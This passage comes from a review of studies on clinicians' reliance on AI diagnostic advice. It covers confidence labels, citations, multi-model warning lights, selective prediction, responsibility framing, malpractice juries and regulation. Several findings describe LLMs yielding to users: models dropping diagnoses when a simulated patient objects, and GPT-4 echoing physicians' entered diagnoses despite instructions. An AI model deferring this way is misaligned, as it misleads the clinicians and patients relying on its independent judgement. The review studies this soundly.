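| Right | Low | Kept a wrong answer in about four fifths of cases |
| Wrong | High | Gave up a right answer in just under a third of cases |
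| Wrong | Low | Gave up a right answer in about an eighth of cases |

Participants were more willing to follow confident advice, which helped them when the advice was right and harmed them when it was wrong.

A hospital should not expect the 20-point gain from installing a well-calibrated model. The researchers applied the term "calibrated" to single answers, but calibration is a property of many predictions together. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers a confidence of 80%, about 20 of them will be wrong, and the researchers would have called those 20 labels miscalibrated if they read "highly confident". The participants benefited from labels that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to discrimination than to calibration.

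No participant saw the AI's answers without a label, so the gain also includes the benefit of the advice itself. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels appeared on different puzzles, and everyone saw the puzzles in the same order. Differences in difficulty or practice could therefore account for some of the gap between 20 points and 2.

People rated advice with calibrated labels as slightly more useful than advice with miscalibrated ones (2.21 against 2.09 on a scale from 1 to 4). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed the miscalibration. But the difference could arise even if nobody sensed it, if the calibrated set contained a larger share of highly confident answers, because people rated highly confident advice at 2.48 and slightly confident advice at 1.87.

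### Clinicians and the scores of working models

Clinicians also seem to follow confident advice more readily. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), 28 professionals, most of them radiologists, assessed breast ultrasound images with a model that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased their trust in the model but also led them to rely on it too much and reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them less likely to agree with the model and slower to reach a diagnosis.

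The design may have exaggerated the over-reliance, because participants entered their own diagnosis only if they rated their agreement with the model below 3 out of 5. They also all used the versions of the software in the same order, from simplest to most elaborate, so practice or fatigue may have influenced how they responded to each version.

In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026), five medical experts saw a model's classifications of blood cells with an uncertainty score. The model compresses each image into a small set of features and then rebuilds the image from them. A poor reconstruction suggests the cell is unlike those in the training data, so the model's classification is more likely to be wrong. The score gives more weight to the parts of the image that matter most for the classification.

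The experts judged nine images. The model had classified three correctly with low uncertainty, three wrongly with high uncertainty, and three wrongly with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the model in 12 of their 30 responses to wrong classifications (40%). The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent over-reliance.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the result does not show that the experts ignored the scores. Half of the wrong classifications had low uncertainty, so the score gave the experts no reason to doubt them. If all 12 mistaken agreements were with those classifications, the experts were using the score as intended and the problem was the score. If the agreements were split evenly between those classifications and the rest, the experts were making little use of it. The published total does not show which happened, and the study did not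 include a comparison with experts who saw no score.

The choice of images also made the uncertainty score less reliable in the survey than it normally is. Half of the survey's low-uncertainty classifications were wrong, compared with only about 0.3% of the lowest-uncertainty classifications in the model's larger test set. Outside the survey, an expert would usually be right to trust a low score.

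The experts then saw which parts of each cell had made the model uncertain. This tended to increase their confidence in correct classifications and reduce it in misclassifications with high uncertainty. The effect on misclassifications with low uncertainty was mixed. In four responses, experts became more confident in one of these misclassifications. They explained that the highlighted features matched their own doubts about the cell, and this match seems to have reassured them about the model's answer.

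This kind of explanation could also help a clinician decide what to find out next. Wang and colleagues describe a 71-year-old man whom another model had wrongly flagged as having lung cancer. About half of the uncertainty came from the entry "smoker: yes", and an oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much the patient smoked.

### Citations as a sign of reliability

Physicians may infer confidence from features of an answer that were not designed to express it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with advice from an LLM. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The researchers also compared advice that came with a supporting citation with advice that did not, using Schemmer's two measures of reliance:

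| | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted by physicians who had been wrong | 34% | 77% |
| Wrong advice rejected by physicians who had been right | 92% | 35% |

Without a citation, physicians accepted 34% of the correct advice and 8% of the incorrect advice, a gap of 26 percentage points. With a citation, they accepted 77% and 65%, a gap of 12 points. Physicians relied much more on advice that had a citation, but they were worse at telling whether it was correct. The researchers grouped the answers by whether they had a citation, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed.

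A physician can check whether a citation supports the advice, but she can't check a confidence score in this way. These results suggest that many physicians treated the presence of a citation as enough reason to trust the advice.

### A traffic light for an LLM's advice

An LLM's stated confidence is a poor basis for warnings because it varies so little. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), models acting as clinicians rated their confidence in their leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5 in almost every conversation, much like the dermatology models described earlier.

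The models' internal probabilities were more informative about whether they would keep a diagnosis when challenged. The researchers calculated these probabilities for six open models before each model had written anything, then had a simulated patient disagree. The models abandoned their diagnosis in 75.3% of conversations where they had been least certain, and in 46.0% of those where they had been most certain. But a diagnosis that a model keeps can still be wrong. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found that neither the model's confidence nor its entropy was associated with better diagnostic accuracy, although its confidence rose as conversations went on.

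Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) instead had several models rate each piece of advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports their randomised trial with 72 physicians who had training in AI.

Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating with a red, orange or green light.

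According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light depended on the average confidence of three LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Red meant this average was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests. Orange meant it was above that accuracy but below 100%, and green meant all three models were 100% confident.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 85%. If the three models rate a recommendation at 95%, 90% and 60%, the average is about 82% and the light is red. If the lowest rating is 85% instead of 60%, the average is 90% and the light is orange. A red light could therefore appear even when two of the three models are quite confident in the recommendation.

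Reviewers scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Reviewers gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, as well as for the final diagnosis. The average gain of 7.6 points therefore doesn't mean that 7.6% more diagnoses were right. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from the cases with wrong advice.

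The trial cannot separate the effects of the light and the accuracy figure, because every physician in the treatment group had access to both. The accuracy figure may have made physicians more careful about all the advice, while the light may have directed their attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Only the light could help them tell good advice from bad in a particular case. To find out which mattered, researchers would need to add a group that sees only the light and another that sees only the accuracy figure.

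The distinction matters because half of the recommendations in the trial contained errors, so general caution would have helped more than it would with an AI that is rarely wrong. A light that flags the right cases would still be useful, although some of its warnings would be false alarms.

### When the models agree and are all wrong

The trial was also a fairly easy test for the light, because the researchers had inserted the errors deliberately. GPT-5.1 had not necessarily made those mistakes itself, and there was no particular reason to expect them from the other two models. In ordinary use, any errors in ChatGPT's advice would be the model's own, and GPT-5.1 might well repeat the reasoning that led to them when it rated the advice.

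Using models from different companies reduces this problem only if the models make different mistakes. Suppose that each of three models fails to notice 20% of errors. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they always fail on the same cases, all three will miss 20%, and the second and third models will catch no errors that the first missed.

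*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many models' answers to multiple sets of questions and found that pairs of models often agreed even when both were wrong. In one set, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors. More accurate rating models would therefore miss fewer errors, but the errors they did miss could be harder to detect through disagreement between models.

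Asking one model the same question repeatedly has a similar weakness, because the model can keep giving the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 per question in each set-up. In one group of results on the science questions, the model's answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller check, models from another company also tended to make confident errors on the same questions.

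These were general test questions, so the percentages may not carry over to medical advice, but the same problem could plausibly occur there. All three models may accept a wrong diagnosis in a patient's notes from an earlier visit, or repeat an outdated treatment recommendation from their training data. The light would then be orange or green, and the physician would have less reason to check than if she had seen no light.

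### Hiding the predictions most likely to be wrong

A system could also avoid misleading clinicians by withholding unreliable outputs, a design called selective prediction. Researchers have often estimated its benefits with simulations that assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, clinicians decide as they would have without AI.

In *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. As in Jabbour's earlier experiment on heatmaps, the clinicians judged which of three conditions, if any, were causing each patient's acute respiratory failure. They also chose treatments.

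Each clinician assessed three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw its accurate predictions, but where it was likely to mislead them, they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Before the AI cases, this second group had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

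The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnostic judgements | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Missed diagnoses, among patients with the condition | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| False diagnoses, among patients without it | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |

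Wrong predictions reduced diagnostic accuracy by 10 percentage points, and hiding them recovered most of the loss. But with the predictions hidden, clinicians missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones than they did without AI. In 100 patients with a condition and 100 without it, they would miss 39 diagnoses and make 27 false ones without AI, compared with 46 and 21 with the predictions hidden. The total number of errors is almost the same (66 and 67).

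Missed diagnoses rose by about 18% in relative terms, but the increase was not statistically significant. Missed treatments rose by a statistically significant 35%. A missed treatment might leave a patient with pneumonia without antibiotics, while a false diagnosis might lead to antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them. Hospitals would have to weigh these harms before adopting selective prediction, because overall accuracy counts both errors equally.

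Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite having passed the check. Others may have focused on the conditions the AI did give a prediction for. If the screen showed a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, for example, pneumonia might have seemed enough to explain the patient's breathlessness. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the AI withheld a prediction (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, versus 1.17 without AI), so the message may have changed how they reasoned.

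The order of the cases is another possible explanation. Everyone assessed the patients without AI first, and no group continued without it. If clinicians became more reluctant to diagnose anything as the survey went on, missed diagnoses would have risen and false diagnoses would have fallen even without the message. The comparison between the two randomised groups avoids this problem and supports the finding that hiding wrong predictions reduces false diagnoses, but the two groups missed diagnoses at nearly the same rate (44% and 46%).

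The harm from wrong predictions also seemed to depend on training. Physician assistants and nurse practitioners lost 21 percentage points of accuracy when they saw wrong predictions and regained 15 when the AI withheld them. Physicians lost 6 points and regained 4. The study was too small to test this difference statistically.

### What a realistic rule would hide

The researchers deliberately made the hiding rule nearly ideal by hand-picking the predictions to hide, knowing the patients' diagnoses, rather than building a method to detect unreliable ones. The AI made 135 predictions about the study's 45 patients. The 28 selected for hiding were right only 10% of the time, and the other 107 were right 91% of the time. The rule therefore hid about 25 of the AI's roughly 35 errors and only about three correct predictions.

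This was a sensible way to study how clinicians respond to a missing prediction, but a deployed system would have to decide which predictions to hide without knowing the diagnosis. Senoglu and colleagues suggest using the model's stated confidence, for instance by showing advice only when that confidence is at least 6 on a scale from 1 to 10.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the AI in Jabbour's experiment had confidence scores with an AUROC of 0.69, the average for the model that Senoglu and colleagues trained, and the scores for right and wrong predictions followed bell curves of equal width. If the system hid the 28 predictions with the lowest scores, it would hide about 13 errors and 15 correct predictions. Clinicians would still see about 22 errors, compared with about 10 under the researchers' rule.

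The hidden correct predictions would be a loss, because seeing the AI's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 80% to about 85% on the conditions where it was mostly right. The errors still shown would have higher confidence scores. If the screen displayed those scores, clinicians might find these errors especially convincing, as the people solving logic puzzles did. They might also assume that the system had removed anything doubtful, and check the remaining predictions less carefully. Jabbour's experiment could not test this properly, because its rule left so few errors on the screen.

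## Reading order, responsibility and liability

A hospital can change how much clinicians rely on AI without changing what the software displays. It can decide whether they see the AI's advice before or after forming their own opinion, and it can tell them who will be held responsible for a mistake. Courts and regulators also influence these choices.

### Before or after the clinician's own opinion

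A clinician who sees the AI's advice first may anchor on it. If she records her own diagnosis first, she can compare the two opinions, but she may be reluctant to give hers up, and the extra step takes time.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both reading orders with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour for up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse each case, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group of 27 physicians read the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using their usual reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise their answers.

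The AI-first group averaged 85% and the AI-second group 82%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 points in favour of AI-first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16), but this was one of several comparisons in a trial the researchers call exploratory.

The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians usually gained by deferring to it. A trial with such an accurate AI favours whichever order makes people defer more, and it cannot show which order better protects patients when the AI is wrong. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8%. The other group gave no unaided answers, so it has no comparable figures. Pesapane's mammography experiment used wrong advice, and the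 order made little difference. There is therefore little evidence that forming an opinion first prevents automation bias.

The order also affected the AI's advice. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group to see whether the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases where the physician had already entered them, but in only 3% where the AI went first. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when it was instructed to disregard them.

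A physician in this position could easily become too confident. If the AI repeats her diagnosis because she typed it in, its agreement adds little evidence, and treating it as a second opinion would be the double counting described earlier. To avoid this, the software could analyse the case without her answers and hold back the result until she has recorded them, though the trial did not test that arrangement.

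### Withholding advice that misleads its readers

Researchers in Beijing proposed a form of selective prediction that hides AI outputs more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them. They had 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals look for a ruptured anterior cruciate ligament on 200 knee MRI scans. Each clinician read every scan once with AI and once without, at least 14 days apart and in random order.

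The AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, above the AI's own accuracy of about 91%. When clinicians had been wrong alone and the AI was right, they reached the right diagnosis with its help 97% of the time. When they had been right alone and the AI was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis 24% of the time. These clinicians therefore failed to follow correct advice much less often than the professionals in Cabitza's experiments.

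The AI may not have caused all the errors in that 24%. When the clinician had been wrong reading alone and the AI was also wrong, the clinician still switched to the right diagnosis in 38% of readings, so opinions about the hardest scans evidently varied from one reading to the next.

The screen showed a confidence score based on how often the AI had been right on earlier scans with similar outputs. Before the test, the researchers warned the clinicians that diagnoses with 25% or 50% confidence were highly unreliable. At 25% confidence, the AI still misled them more often than it corrected them. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them.

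To decide which advice to hide, the researchers modelled how the chances of correcting and misleading a clinician changed with the AI's raw output, a number from 0 to 1. The AI was more likely to mislead clinicians than to correct them when its output was between about 0.10 and 0.88, which was true of only 16 of the 200 scans. Hiding the AI's diagnosis for those scans would have reduced the number of times it misled clinicians from 132 to 77 and the number of times it corrected them from 833 to 806. Total mistakes would have fallen from 290 to 265, a reduction of less than one per clinician. The range varied with expertise, starting at 0.03 for specialists and 0.13 for clinicians without sports medicine training, so a hospital would need data on its own staff to set the rule.

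No clinician worked under this rule. The researchers estimated its effect by using each clinician's unaided diagnosis wherever the rule would hide the AI's. Jabbour's experiment on selective prediction gives reason to doubt this estimate, because clinicians missed more treatments when the AI withheld a prediction than when they worked without AI. The Beijing team also chose the range and measured the benefit on the same readings, which tends to make a rule look better than it would on new cases.

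### Telling physicians who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied who would be accountable for a diagnosis. They analysed results from 96 licensed physicians in China, 24 in each of four groups, who diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national medical licensing examination. For each case, the physicians gave a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could revise their own.

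Three groups first read a statement of how accountability was divided between clinicians and the AI's developers, and a prompt reinforced it before they made their final diagnosis. In the "full responsibility" group, the physician was solely accountable. In the "equal responsibility" group, the physician and the developers shared accountability equally. In the "dynamic responsibility" group, reminders of accountability appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. A control group received no such statement.

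| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect on accuracy or calibration. Equal responsibility made calibration much worse and may have lowered accuracy (p = 0.07). The dynamic group was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7) and better calibrated.

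The calibration result does not show that the dynamic group became better at recognising doubtful diagnoses. The gap must compare each physician's average confidence with their share of correct answers, because a case-by-case gap could hardly be as small as 0.04 when 28% of the diagnoses were wrong. If the gaps were mostly overconfidence, average confidence was about 74% in the control group and 76% in the dynamic group. Calibration would then have improved because accuracy rose while confidence stayed about the same. In the equal group, confidence would have been about 88% with only half the diagnoses right.

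Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt. Their other results complicate this explanation. Physicians in both the equal and the dynamic groups agreed with the AI more and revised their diagnoses more than the control group did. GPT-5.2 probably answers most licensing questions correctly, and if so, following it more should have helped both groups. The dynamic group may have been more selective about when to follow it, but with 24 people per group, chance could also explain much of the difference between the groups.

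All three statements came with prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the dynamic reminder's timing from that of its content. If the timing is what matters, a hospital could add such a reminder cheaply. But clinicians who see it every day might stop reading it, a risk Liu and Wu acknowledge.

### How mock jurors judge a doctor who overrules AI

Nobody in that experiment could be sued, but a doctor in practice may consider how her decision would look in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a report for Axios, describes a 2025 study in the journal NEJM AI by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues. The researchers asked US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary suit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. The experiment had two versions, one about a brain bleed and the other about a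 lung cancer. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 participants took part in one version and 682 in the other.

AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post from a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had found the brain bleed the radiologist had missed, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. However, jurors were no more lenient when the AI had made the same mistake than when the radiologist had used no AI, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*.

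This gives radiologists a reason to act on the AI's findings even when they disagree. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and she is right about 98 of them. If she dismisses every flag, two patients may sue her, and the records will show that the AI was right. If she orders further tests for all 100, she avoids both suits, but 98 people have unnecessary tests. Bernstein is concerned about this kind of defensive medicine, which raises costs and makes patients anxious.

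Her decisions would look like automation bias even though she did not overtrust the software. In Lee and See's terms, her reliance would not match her trust. Teaching her to judge the AI's reliability would do little to change her behaviour, because she already judges it correctly.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors weakened the effect. In one version of the study, jurors learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms, and the share siding with the patient in the brain-bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. Bettelheim also reports a follow-up study in which prospective jurors placed less blame on doctors who double-checked the AI's results, although doctors may not have time to do so.

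### When the doctor overrules AI to give standard care

Other experiments suggest that disagreeing with AI is not always risky. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI about her chemotherapy. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a non-standard one, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, so higher ratings mean less risk of liability.

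Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new participants in the United States and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts rather than juries.

| AI's advice and physician's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
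|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The article prints 60.07 for the German physicians' rating of accepting a non-standard dose, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to give the standard dose, but this physician had departed from ordinary practice as well as from the AI's advice. A physician who rejected non-standard advice gave the usual dose. In the later study, all three groups judged this about as reasonable as accepting the advice, whereas US adults in 2020 had slightly preferred acceptance.

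The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among US adults, from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, although the overall pattern persisted, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise. The two studies recruited people through different survey companies, so a change in public attitudes is only one possible explanation.

These results concern treatment. A doctor who overrules an AI's drug recommendation can point to the standard dose, but a radiologist who misses a bleed has no such defence. This may be why the radiology jurors judged disagreement with the AI more harshly, although the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

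None of this research measures a doctor's actual risk of losing a suit. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments were asked to assume that harm had occurred, so the results don't account for how likely harm was. Participants also read short scenarios, while real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case. Tobia and colleagues note that many more malpractice suits settle than reach a jury. Experts told Bettelheim that there are few legal precedents for how AI changes liability in a field such as radiology.

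For now, doctors seem likely to take most of the blame. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently viewed physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. This resembles the "full responsibility" condition in the Chinese experiment, a condition that did not improve diagnoses. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

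### What US guidance asks makers to disclose

The FDA published its current guidance on decision-support software on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA staff members (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The disclosure advice is for makers who want the exemption from device regulation described earlier. Image-analysis software does not qualify for that exemption.

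The FDA recommends that makers describe the data in enough detail for clinicians to judge whether the data represent their patients. It also recommends describing the validation results, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or varies widely. A doctor could then learn, for instance, that nobody has tested a risk calculator on children. To avoid information overload, the FDA advises makers to put the details most relevant to the decision first. It also says some makers may need to test whether users can review the software's recommendations in practice.

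The agency's list of recommendations does not include providing a confidence score for each output or having clinicians form their own opinion before seeing the software's.

The 2026 version also changed the FDA's objection to software for time-critical decisions. In 2022 the agency held that such software did not count as merely supporting a clinician's judgement. It now objects that clinicians lack time for review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the overall approach is the same and that the agency still has not explained when a decision counts as time-critical. Software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is a clear case, and Faruq and Deoras list it as a regulated device.

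The exemption rests on the idea that clinicians with enough time and information will rely on their own judgement. The physicians in the experiment on citations often did not, although they could have checked the sources.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. As adopted in 2024, Article 13 requires makers to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, how they measured it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. They must also give users the information they need to interpret the output and use it appropriately.

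Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article also mentions automation bias by name and requires makers to enable these people to remain aware of it. (The Act deals with AI literacy in a separate article.)

Awareness alone may not achieve much. The clinicians in the knee study were warned about unreliable outputs, and the AI still misled them. Article 14 also does not mention the opposite danger, that clinicians will reject correct advice, so a hospital could satisfy its wording by encouraging doctors to distrust everything the software produces.

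Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply to diagnostic software, though its makers must comply with the EU's medical-device rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. The National Law Review lists medical devices among those products.

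## What general AI literacy education achieves

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, on AI literacy, covers AI systems at every level of risk, so unlike Articles 13 and 14 it already applies to hospitals that use diagnostic software. Under the current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, makers of AI systems and organisations that use them must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the people who operate the systems for them. They must consider what those people already know, the context in which they will use the system, and the people on whom they will use it.

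The 2024 version of the article was stricter and required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy as far as they could. The amended article, in force since 27 July 2026, adds that they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. According to Cuatrecasas, the European Commission had wanted to drop the direct duty, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it as a duty to "support" literacy. The Commission must now publish practical examples of how to comply.

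The National Law Review reports that the European Commission's guidance of May 2025, issued before the amendment, recommends teaching staff what AI is, how it works, which AI their organisation uses, and what its opportunities and dangers are. The Commission also warned that asking staff to read a system's instructions may often be insufficient. But Article 4 does not require anyone to check whether training improves decisions, so a hospital could comply by running a course that has no effect on its doctors' diagnoses.

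### What the courses teach

General AI literacy education covers how AI works, what it can do, how to use it and its risks. *Assessing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence education and training for healthcare workers* (Woods, Lyons and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of such courses, identified through a search in August 2024. The courses had about 2,160 learners in total, and twelve lasted less than a week. Eighteen included an introduction to AI and 13 covered its limitations and risks, but only about nine taught safe use in clinical practice or critical appraisal. Two had learners review existing AI tools.

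Woods and colleagues do not discuss calibration or base rates as course topics. Some courses may have touched on them under critical appraisal, but the median course covered five topics, so a short course could not have spent long on either.

General AI literacy courses can be short. *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* (Al-Qaaneh, 2026) describes *AI Skills in Medicine*, a 90-minute recorded course. The course introduces AI for diagnosis, treatment, prediction and triage, and emphasises ethical and responsible use. Short segments cover privacy, how to customise an account and how best to use AI in clinical reasoning. The course also instructs physicians to examine the AI's reasoning before accepting an answer. The paper's description of the course does not mention calibration or base rates.

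*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes the other, a 30-minute workshop for hospital residents. Residents give an LLM an invented patient's history, compare the answers in small groups and learn a structured way to appraise them. They learn something useful about how LLMs fail by seeing that the same model can give different answers, but half an hour is not enough to learn how often it is wrong on particular kinds of case.

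Health Education England, then the English health service's training body, interviewed clinicians about their confidence in AI. Its *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* draws on those interviews to describe what clinicians ought to learn. It says they should treat an AI output as an uncertain estimate, much as they would an outside opinion, and decide how much confidence it deserves for each patient. An AI that performs well overall may still deserve little confidence in a particular case.

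The document uses "brittleness" to describe how an AI's performance can drop rapidly at the edge of the range of cases it was built for. It also explains that the AI may fail on different cases from those that humans find hard, so a clinician's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to when the AI will be wrong. It addresses both over-reliance and under-reliance, advising clinicians to question predictions that contradict other evidence but also to take them seriously, because the AI may have found a real pattern that a human would miss.

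This advice is sound, but it does not tell a clinician how to decide which of the two she is facing. The interviewees expected clinicians to build on their existing skill at judging how far to trust a laboratory result. In the survey by Morgan and colleagues, practitioners greatly overestimated the chance of disease after a positive test, which suggests that this skill is weaker than the interviewees believed.

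The document's own example gives the PSA blood test for prostate cancer a "75 per cent false positive rate" and a 15% false negative rate. In the usual sense of those terms, the test would be positive in 85% of men with cancer and 75% of men without it, so a positive result would raise a 20% probability of cancer only to about 22%. The 75% is almost certainly the share of men with a raised result who do not have cancer. That share depends on the base rate, and confusing it with the share of men without cancer who test positive is close to the mistake that Morgan's respondents probably made.

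### How the courses measure success

Woods and colleagues sorted the outcomes with the Kirkpatrick-Barr model, a standard scale for evaluating training. Some studies appear at several levels.

| What the study measured | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Learners' reactions, such as satisfaction | 19 |
| Attitudes, including confidence in one's own ability | 21 |
| Knowledge or skills | 6 |
| Behaviour at work | 2 |
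| Changes in how an organisation works | 0 |
| Benefit to patients | 0 |

The two studies of behaviour reported that learners went on to do AI research, start projects at work or seek further training, but neither examined diagnoses.

Measuring clinicians' attitudes to AI is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions, because it isn't clear which changes in attitude are improvements. The effects that Woods and colleagues list include greater willingness to use AI and, after a one-hour lecture, less concern about it. In the residents' workshop, concern about inaccurate predictions rose from 69.8% to 88.6%, which also looks like progress. Either change could improve or worsen a clinician's reliance on AI, depending on whether she had trusted it too much or too little, and on how good her AI is.

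The share of residents who felt confident about appraising AI output rose from 60.4% before the workshop to 79.5% afterwards. But 53 residents answered the first survey and only 44 the second, so the number who felt confident rose only from 32 to 35. The surveys were anonymous, and if less confident residents were also less likely to answer the second one, much of the improvement could be due to who responded. *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students* avoided this problem by following the same 139 students, whose average rating of their own AI literacy rose from 3.57 to 4.23. This is better evidence that the students felt more capable, but it does not show whether their ability improved.

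### Trained physicians and planted errors

A trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Pakistan did measure physicians' decisions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, tested 44 of them between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

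Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive error-free recommendations and the other 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

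Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. They marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis, as in the traffic-light trial. The leading diagnosis counted most, earning 18 points for the best answer and 9 for a reasonable alternative, and the researchers also reported this score separately.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
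|---|---|---|---|
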